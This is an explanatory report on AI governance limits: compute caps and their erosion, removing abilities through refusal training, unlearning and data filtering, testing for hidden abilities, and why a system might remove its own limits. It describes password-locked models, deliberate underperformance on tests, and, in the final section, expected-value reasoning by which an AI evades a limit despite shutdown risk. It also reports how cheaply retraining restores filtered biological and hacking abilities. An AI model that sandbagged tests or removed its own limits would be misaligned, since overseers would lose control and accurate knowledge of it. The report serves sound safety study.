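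MIRI proposes a low threshold mainly because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. The threshold also leaves some room for algorithms to improve in the year or two before an agreement could take effect. At Carlsmith's rate, a brain would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 30 years, but the match is a coincidence. MIRI doesn't use it as an argument, and it isn't evidence that a model trained at the threshold would have human ability.

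To enforce the ban, the coalition of signatories would require anyone with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that they would need 730 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if they ran continuously at their full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, which is more typical of real training, the run would take five years.

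The laws in force are much weaker. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order, according to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The provider may contest the presumption. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A company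 that met these requirements could train a model with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in either place without breaking the threshold rules.

### How a fixed cap erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed halves every *d* months, then after *t* months a cap of *C* operations allows as much ability as

*C* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

operations allowed at the start. With *d* = 8, three years contain 4.5 halvings, and 2<sup>4.5</sup> is about 23. A run at MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would by then be worth 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> of today's operations, more than five times what DeepSeek-R1 used. Thresholds for duties erode too. A model that narrowly escaped the EU's rules in three years' time could be as capable as one trained today with 23 times the threshold.

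*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the eight-month figure from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated it for 2012 to 2023. The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is close to that. He pooled four earlier results into a growth rate of 0.92 log points a year. Efficiency therefore multiplies by *e*<sup>0.92</sup>, or 2.5, every year, so *d* is about nine months and the same cap allows 16 times as much effective computing after three years. His range of 0.42 to 2.02 gives a three-year factor of 3.5 to about 430.

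Tadepalli focused mainly on the cost of running a model at a given level of ability, so his figure suits a rate cap better than a training cap. Other estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at only 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, including gains from better data and later training stages. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a final estimate of 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

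| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time | Value of a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 18 months | 4 times |
| Tadepalli, mainly running cost | 2.5 times | 9 months | 16 times |
| Epoch AI, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months | 23 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10 times | 3.6 months | 1,000 times |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 20 times | 2.8 months | 8,000 times |

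At 10 times a year, MIRI's strict cap would allow as much after three years as Aguirre's permissive one does today.

The estimates disagree partly because the data are poor. A common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the requirement fell. This often leaves only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that means the requirement falls by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, each year. Even a careful analysis depends heavily on its method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, combined many tests into one scale of ability, and different ways of analysing the results gave improvements of 6, 10 or 20 times a year.

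The fastest figures also show how little computing power a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached, often with a stronger model to learn from. If a cap held everyone below the best existing models, these figures would be a fair guide to how soon a permitted training run could equal those models, but a much weaker guide to when one could surpass them.

A cap on the rate of computation used to run AI erodes by the same formula. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, according to an Epoch AI report described in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. In the most striking example, from Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost of answering a hard science question at a fixed accuracy fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months. Price is a poor measure of operations, though, because it also falls when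 chips get cheaper or companies cut their margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to remove both effects in *The Price of Progress* (2025) and attributed a fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. At that pace, an AI running at Aguirre's rate cap could do 27 times as much after three years.

### Whether progress would continue under a cap

All these estimates come from years in which developers were free to use more compute, and some of the progress may have depended on that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older one. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, an increase that required no new invention. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they measured,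 on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more as compute grows.

If growing computing budgets produced much of the gain in efficiency, freezing them would make a cap weaken more slowly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency at a constant 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP doubled about every 13 months. At that rate, the computing power allowed under a cap would be as useful after three years as 7 times that amount today, instead of 23 times. Nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer, so without another equally important invention the cap would weaken even more slowly. This is probably the best argument that a cap could last. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and their conclusions about large models extrapolate by a factor of 100,000.

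Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might also shift to developing algorithms that make increasingly good use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard on the same hardware, is direct evidence that this can work. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. Some of those steps probably made the chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, which would not help under a cap on operations. Even so, a speedup of more than 20 times, though at a very small scale, suggests that progress can continue when compute is fixed.

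In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute needed to develop each of 36 innovations used in training two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, his count gives every innovation equal weight. If two of them supply most of the benefit, the effect of a cap would depend heavily on whether it blocked those two.

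The formula also assumes that *d* stays the same, which is doubtful now that AI does part of the research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). These findings concern overall ability, not training efficiency. But if *d* fell from eight months to four halfway through the three years, the computing power allowed under the cap would end up achieving as much as 108 times that amount did at the start, instead of 23 times.

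### More ability from the same training budget

**Distillation** is training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gets much of the benefit of the larger one's training without repeating it. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. A cap that counts only the small model's training misses most of the computation behind it. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, so the operations an older model uses to write training material appear not to count. Inspectors would at least see that material, because developers would have to hand over all the data for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

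Aguirre's definition closes this gap by including every earlier computation that could have changed the output. If some of the training data came from another model, the computation behind that model counts too. The count stops where a person has made a significant change to the material. This is thorough but may be unworkable. For a model trained on text from the web, much of which now comes from AI, the total might include the compute of every system that wrote some of it. Twenty such systems at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each would put the model over the cap before its own training began. Somebody would also have to decide, for billions of pages, whether a person had changed the text enough to stop the count.

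**Thinking time** adds ability after training has finished. Willison's test of addition is an extreme case. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, on some tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. Repeated attempts also help if someone can check the answers. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). Aguirre's total would include all this extra computation, while MIRI's draft places no limit on it.

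Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The chips that trained it can therefore run thousands of copies. A developer that used 10<sup>24</sup> operations to run a model with 100 billion weights could generate 5 trillion tokens, as much as a person could say in 45,000 years of nonstop talking.

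Running more copies of a weaker AI system can't match a more capable one in every task. Tadepalli objects to models of AI research in which enough first-year students could outdo one of the field's best researchers. Copies help most when they can divide a task or check one another's answers, and they may add little to a problem that needs an idea none of them can have. A cap on training compute would still limit AI to some extent on such problems, but it would do little to stop a large group of competent systems from finding flaws in software or testing small improvements to algorithms.

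### The case for caps that erode

Supporters of caps know that a fixed cap becomes less effective over time. Aguirre wrote that if compute requirements for the most capable systems kept falling as they had in image recognition, by a factor of 2.5 a year, a limit would not be useful for very long. His caps and MIRI's are adjustable for this reason. To hold ability constant, regulators would have to halve the cap every *d* months. If requirements fell by a factor of 10 a year, MIRI's limit would have to drop from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in three years, and 16 H100s at full speed can perform that many operations in less than 18 hours. To enforce the cap, regulators would soon have to inspect ordinary offices, and eventually home computers.

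Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on more capable general AI. They admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that if only compute were limited, better algorithms would still make AI more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to such research. Inspectors would interview researchers and allow only approved methods in training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. These restrictions make a compute cap much more intrusive than it first appears, and its success would depend on controlling ideas, which are harder to count than chips.

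The procedure for changing the cap also has a weakness. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could block a lasting reduction, even if all the inspectors agreed that algorithms had improved.

Chips are easier to control than software because a few companies make almost all of them. Aguirre proposes building controls into the chips, so that each could connect only to approved chips or would need regular permission to keep working. A chip could also prove where it is by answering a coded signal. If the answer came back within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because light could not travel farther and return in that time.

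Counting chips already sold is harder. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but smuggled chips leave no reliable records. Barnett warns that the absolute number of chips outside the system matters, however small their share. Better algorithms reduce the number a violator needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Developers are also learning to train one model across many small clusters, each of which might be legal by itself. This is why the MIRI draft limits memory as well as speed.

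The remaining defence of a cap is that delay is useful even if the cap eventually fails. A cap set *k* times below the dangerous level lasts *d* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* months, where *d* is the number of months it takes for compute requirements to halve. A thousandfold margin lasts 6.6 years if they halve every eight months, but only three years at Epoch AI's best guess. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. It may be enough to set up inspections or test a new safety method, but Scher and colleagues think the technical problems could take decades. Waiting to adopt an agreement also uses up the margin. In their 2026 version, published eight months after the first, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett still describe the proposal as technically sufficient "if implemented today", though if efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same amount of compute would by then have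 achieved nearly five times as much.

### What would count as evidence

Experiments could largely settle the disagreement about erosion. Epoch AI suggests, among other things, repeating the comparisons of old and new algorithms with much larger budgets, and observing what happens to progress when researchers are short of compute. The case for caps would be strengthened if teams with fixed compute budgets soon stopped improving, or if their best new methods worked only in runs that exceeded those budgets. It would be weakened if those teams kept matching models trained with ten times as much compute a year earlier.

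Inspectors under MIRI's agreement would produce such evidence by evaluating models trained with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If models trained with the same compute stopped getting better, MIRI thinks people might become able to predict what a given amount of compute can produce, and regulators could then set the cap with some confidence. If the models kept improving despite the ban on research, the coalition would have to lower the cap or admit that it had failed. Barnett's example of outright failure is a dangerous model that anyone could train on a single consumer graphics card.

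Evidence about danger is much harder to agree on. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions after researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want controls on misuse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it still unclear which conditions should decide when to relax such limits. MIRI's position is that nobody can tell in advance which larger model would be dangerous. Opponents of a cap may point out that models trained far above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP have not caused a catastrophe, but this doesn't count against MIRI's position, because MIRI already accepts that the models of 2025 were not dangerous in the relevant sense. To change MIRI's mind, an opponent would need a method that predicts a model's dangerous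 abilities before anyone trains it, and Barnett thinks the field is a long way from having one.

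## Removing abilities from a model and checking that they are gone

A cap on computing power holds back everything a model does, but developers often want a narrower limit, such as one that lets a model help with vaccine research but not with a biological weapon. They mainly try to do this by training a finished model to withhold the unwanted ability, editing the ability out of the finished model (called unlearning), or filtering the training data so that the model never learns it. Withholding is an output limit and filtering is a capability limit. Unlearning is also meant to be a capability limit, but most experiments suggest that it works more like an output limit.

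The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen requests and replies. Once the weights are public, only the limits inside them remain, so researchers judge these limits mainly by how much retraining it takes to restore the ability.

### Training a model to withhold an ability

Developers most often withhold a model's abilities through refusal training, in which they fine-tune the model on examples of declined requests. This training does not reward the model for forgetting the answers.

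Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that withheld an ability so that researchers could see whether tests would find it. They made these "password-locked" models as follows:

1. They took a set of problems and collected two answers to each, one from a weak model and one from a strong model.
2. They paired the strong answer with a copy of the problem that had a password at the beginning and end, and the weak answer with a copy that had no password or a wrong one.
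3. They fine-tuned a model on both kinds of pair.

The finished model performs like the weak one until someone enters the password. Four in five weak examples included a wrong password, presumably to teach the model to respond to the right phrase and not to any odd sentence. Because the experimenters know the password, they can measure the model's full ability and check how much of it a test reveals.

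*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored withheld abilities at negligible cost. In each step, the training program adjusts the model's weights once, after reading a batch of text.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should no longer know, and the retain set stands for everything it should keep. One simple method continues the training with a goal that combines the two:

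minimise *L*<sub>retain</sub> − *λ* × *L*<sub>forget</sub>

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting the text, and *λ* sets the weight given to forgetting. The minus sign makes the program raise the error on the forget set instead of lowering it, as ordinary training does. Since this error has no upper limit, the program can keep raising it until the model loses its other abilities too. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, lists this collapse of general ability as a known risk.

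Other methods work on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. RMU trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activity close to a random pattern, while text from the retain set produces the same activity as before. Circuit breaking is similar, but it makes harmful text produce activity at right angles to the original activity.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's input, output or internal activity while it runs. According to *K-Bench*, these methods preserve general ability but may hide the knowledge without removing it. They also give no protection once the weights are public, because they are not part of the weights.

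### Filtering the training data

Filtering acts before the model has learned anything. The best-known test of it is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, who trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology that bears on biological weapons. For safety, they measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself. Their filter worked in stages:

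1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to matter and passed at once.
3. The strict version of the filter discarded all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and let nearly half of them back in.
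4. O'Brien and colleagues trained new models on the text that was left, repeating some of it so that every model read the same amount, 550 billion tokens.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as the training. The greater burden is the training itself, because filtering can't repair an existing model. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter may have to train another model from scratch.

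Filtering whole documents is also rather crude. An article about growing vegetables without soil may mention salmonella in a single sentence, and a filter for medical knowledge must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. During training, they either showed the model the flagged tokens without teaching it to predict them (loss masking) or replaced them with a blank marker (removal). They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

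Maiwald and colleagues mention a related approach, in which training gathers the unwanted knowledge into a small part of the model so that the developer can remove that part before release. One training run then yields both a full model for trusted users and a version without the ability for everyone else.

### How much retraining restores the ability

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved its immediate aim. In a version of WMDP-Bio where the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored at about chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

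The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models protected by circuit breaking, and for more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

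Resistance to retraining is a matter of degree. The experiment ended at 10,000 steps, which may not be the point at which the ability would have fully returned. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless treat 10,000 steps as the amount of retraining needed to undo the filter, and estimate that a run of that length costs about $50. The retraining used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount" and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

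They put more hope in the right text being hard to find. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection on a truly dangerous subject might need experts who are harder to find. This argument is reasonable when the knowledge is obscure, but much weaker where good textbooks exist. It also means that the protection depends partly on what other people publish after the model's release.

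Unlearning has done worse in such tests. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that separates hidden knowledge from new learning. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then asked about others that nobody could guess from the first group. For information learned in the original training, this restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so a model that first scored 60% would return to about 53%. The retraining text didn't contain the answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

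That result fits Jain and colleagues' view that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote this description at the start of their paper.

Rathi and Radford compared unlearning and filtering directly, on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. When they filtered out individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The fraction was about 1/30 when they filtered out whole documents.

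They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each matched an unfiltered model. Document filtering required 1.5 times as much text as unlearning with RMU, loss masking 3 times as much, and token removal 13 times as much. The RMU model recovered fastest even though it was worse at medical text than the filtered models before retraining. The 7,000-fold slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how durable the removal is, because it measures the model's lack of medical knowledge before retraining. A model without that knowledge can still acquire it quickly if it has already learned the language and the neighbouring sciences.

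A newer experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, from October 2026, gives more reason to be pessimistic about filtering. They trained protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text, and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance at every model size. The table gives the computation this took, in exaFLOP (10<sup>18</sup> operations). The cost for the largest model is the researchers' own estimate, and the other costs assume the same price per operation.

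| Weights in the model | Computation to restore performance | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 exaFLOP | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOP | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOP | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOP | $47–79 |

The cost of retraining rises with model size, which is encouraging, but a laboratory or a determined individual could easily afford even $79. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each training token, retraining took less than half a per cent of the computation used in the original training. The retrained model lost a little of its skill with other proteins.

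The two teams disagree about whether larger models are relatively harder to restore. As model size increased, the retraining needed grew as a share of the original training in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment but shrank in Rathi and Radford's. Much of this difference is probably due to experimental design. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the same amount of retraining would be a smaller share of a larger model's original training. There is less reason to think the results conflict on the absolute amount of retraining, which matters more to someone judging a safeguard.

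Unlearning methods also improved in 2026. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes a test in which models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and were then retrained on a tenth of what they had unlearned. The retraining recovered less when the unlearning method adjusted each matrix of weights as a whole instead of one weight at a time. The best version stayed close to a model that had never seen the material, which is close to the best result unlearning can achieve.

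The proposed explanation is that the new method moves the model's internal activity farther from where it started. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) presents evidence from several model families that the choice of which weights to change also matters. The best weights to change are those that the unwanted knowledge depends on and the wanted knowledge doesn't. Both ideas may be right, since a large change to the wrong weights could be easy to reverse.

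Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more durable when researchers test it on facts they taught the model in a separate round of fine-tuning. Facts from the original training, which include most of what developers worry about, seem harder to remove.

Retraining can also undo unlearning by accident. Businesses often fine-tune open models on their own documents, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text can bring the forgotten material back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect more to the form of the new text than to its subject. A developer who tests a model only by retraining it on related subjects might therefore miss the effect.

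### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed facts but can still understand them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

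Adding circuit breaking helped because it made the models bad at answering such questions even when the text they were given contained the answer. None of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the models were both retrained and given such text.

How serious this is depends on what the model contributes. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can connect a model to a search tool can also search for themselves, so the model may give them little help. That argument is reasonable for a question with a one-line answer but less convincing when the hard part is combining many documents, which people increasingly use these models to do.

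A provider that keeps its weights private can use the weakness to its advantage by training a filtered model and storing the sensitive facts in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. In experiments that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn towards toxic behaviour. They suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, but not behaviour that requires no particular knowledge. An ability such as hacking falls between the two, because it requires some specialised facts but much of it is ordinary skill with software.

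### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial open-weight model, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training while keeping material on general programming. The company's own test measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version trained with the cyberattack material scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) put the score of the previous model, Kimi K3, at 33%.

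The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without the removal scored 57.5 points higher than K3, and the removal eliminated only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Anyone who switched from K3 to K3.1 Pro would still get a far more capable hacking tool. The true effect of the removal may be somewhat larger than 9.5 points, because the test has little room to measure additional ability in a model that already scores 90.5%.

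The effect may have been modest partly because the removal came late in training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot took the material out of mid-training data and the reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. The new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It would therefore still have whatever the base had already learned about attacks.

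The other likely reason is that the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code closely, guess what will happen in unusual conditions, run experiments and learn from the failures. A model that practises programming gets better at all of these, even if it is never shown an attack. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two explanations because both versions were built on the same base. A third version, filtered from the start, would show how much of the remaining 81% came from the base's training data.

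If general skill rises faster than removal lowers the targeted ability, a developer can report a successful removal with every release and still publish a more dangerous model each time. Comparing a model with its unfiltered version shows whether the filter had an effect. To decide whether the model is safe to publish, the developer also needs a fixed level of ability that the model must stay below. Moonshot's stated aim, to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, is not a fixed limit, because it becomes easier to meet whenever a rival releases a stronger model.

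British and American government evaluators also tested K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 got to step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That score is close to the 33% from Moonshot's test, but the tests are different, so the scores don't confirm each other. Running the government test on both versions of K3.1 Pro would check the removal better than one company benchmark does, particularly if the evaluators repeated it after some retraining.

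### Telling a missing ability from an unshown one

A model can score low for many reasons besides lacking the knowledge. It may have learned to decline such questions, misunderstood the format, or lacked room to work out the answer, as happened in Willison's test of addition. Models may also underperform deliberately when they detect that they are being tested.

A model can score above chance on some multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. On the original WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing randomly among the four options should score about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

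Chance can also hide real knowledge. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A model that knows one answer in 20 and guesses the rest will score about 29%, compared with 25% for guessing alone. With 868 questions, luck can move a guesser's score by up to about 3 points either way, so an evaluator could just about detect the difference. With 100 questions, luck can move the score by more than 8 points, and a model that knew a tenth of the answers could be mistaken for one that knew none.

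Fine-tuning gives evaluators better evidence, because it can bring out an ability that ordinary questions miss. Deeb and Roger's method, with a comparison model added, works like this:

1. The evaluator divides the facts in question into two groups, such that nobody could work out the second from the first.
2. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on the first group and tests it on the second.
3. The evaluator does the same to a model that never learned the subject.
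4. If the first model improves much more than the second, it already had the knowledge.

The comparison model is essential because retraining can raise a score in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on false biology to try to make their ignorance last longer, but the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. A comparison model would gain from that familiarity too. The figures below are invented and assume a test with four options per question.

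| | Before retraining | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the knowledge hidden | 27% | 61% |
| Model that never learned the subject | 26% | 33% |

An evaluator who saw only the first column would think the two models had equally little knowledge. The second column shows that retraining adds about 7 points to the score of a model with no hidden knowledge, so the other 27 points of the first model's gain came from knowledge it already had.

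The test is harder to apply to a skill such as programming than to a list of facts, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others. The evaluator therefore has to look at how quickly the model improves. Recovery after a handful of examples suggests that the model had the ability all along, whereas a model that improves slowly, at about the same rate as the comparison model, seems to be learning it for the first time. Rathi and Radford found that the error of the model treated with RMU dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved more gradually.

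Even a careful test of this kind can't prove that an ability is absent. O'Brien and colleagues say that their attempts give only a lower bound on what somebody else might recover. If 10,000 steps of training on one set of text fail to restore an ability, more steps or different text might still restore it. O'Brien and colleagues could train a comparison model because their models were fairly small, but few developers will train a leading model twice to find out what a filter did.

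### A checklist for claims of removal

Anyone who has to judge a developer's claim that a model has lost an ability can work through these points:

1. Find out how the developer removed it. Refusal training leaves the ability in place and unlearning often does. For filtering, ask which stages of training the filter covered, since a late filter leaves whatever the model learned earlier.
2. Compare the score with three others: the same model without the removal, the previous model, and a fixed level that would be dangerous. K3.1 Pro looks safer than it might have been by the first comparison and much more capable by the second.
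3. Check that the test could have found the ability. It should have enough questions to rule out luck, resist guessing, use more than one format and give the model room to reason.
4. Ask for results on each part of the subject. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model with a viral filter, one family of viruses accounted for about 77% of the lost ability to predict viral proteins, so the average said little about the other families.
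5. Ask how much retraining the model withstood, in tokens and in dollars, and whether the ability had returned when the test stopped. The developer should have tested facts that were not in the retraining text and compared the result with a model that never learned them.
6. Look for tests after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text of several kinds. Customers will do this to an open model without meaning any harm.
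7. Look for tests in which the model had the missing facts in its prompt or could search for them. A filter that passes every other test can fail this one.
8. See who ran the tests and when. Cheaper computing and better public data make retraining easier, so a result can go out of date even though the model hasn't changed.
9. Measure the cost to wanted abilities, starting with the nearest ones. Rathi and Radford's token filter had no noticeable effect on the other sciences but slightly lowered scores in biology, which an average over all subjects would have hidden. For a model with reduced hacking skill, the evaluator should test whether it can still find and repair flaws in its users' own software.

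## Keeping a limit in place when someone gains by removing it

A developer can test how well a limit works before releasing a system, but how long the limit lasts depends on who would benefit from removing it. The system itself might benefit if its task needs more time or memory than the limit allows. Rival developers can win customers with a stronger product, and users may want the full ability they are paying for or already have in a file on their own computers.

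### Why a system might remove its own limit

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. His example was a robot built only to play good chess. More computing power would let it examine more moves, and money would buy more computing power, so it has reason to acquire both as means to playing better chess. Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

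For a limit on memory, speed or reasoning, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how far it expects them to advance a goal, and it looks far enough ahead to include preparations.
2. More memory, speed or reasoning would advance that goal noticeably.
3. The system can recognise the limit and has some way to remove it.
4. The expected benefit outweighs the risks, such as being caught and shut down.

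The second and fourth premises depend heavily on the system's goal. Suppose removing a limit carries a 2% risk (an invented figure) that supervisors notice and shut the system down before it achieves anything.

| Goal | Result with the limit | Expected result after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Finish an easy report (99% likely with the limit, 99.9% without) | 99% | 97.9% |
| Finish a hard calculation (60% likely with the limit, 99% without) | 60% | 97.0% |
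| Make as many paper clips as possible (100 with the limit, 1,000 without) | 100 | 980 |

In the first case, a small risk of shutdown is enough to protect the limit. In the third, the system does better by removing the limit whenever the risk of shutdown is below 90%. The hard calculation is probably the most useful case for designers, because the goal is modest and finite, yet the limit hinders it and the system has a strong reason to get around the limit.

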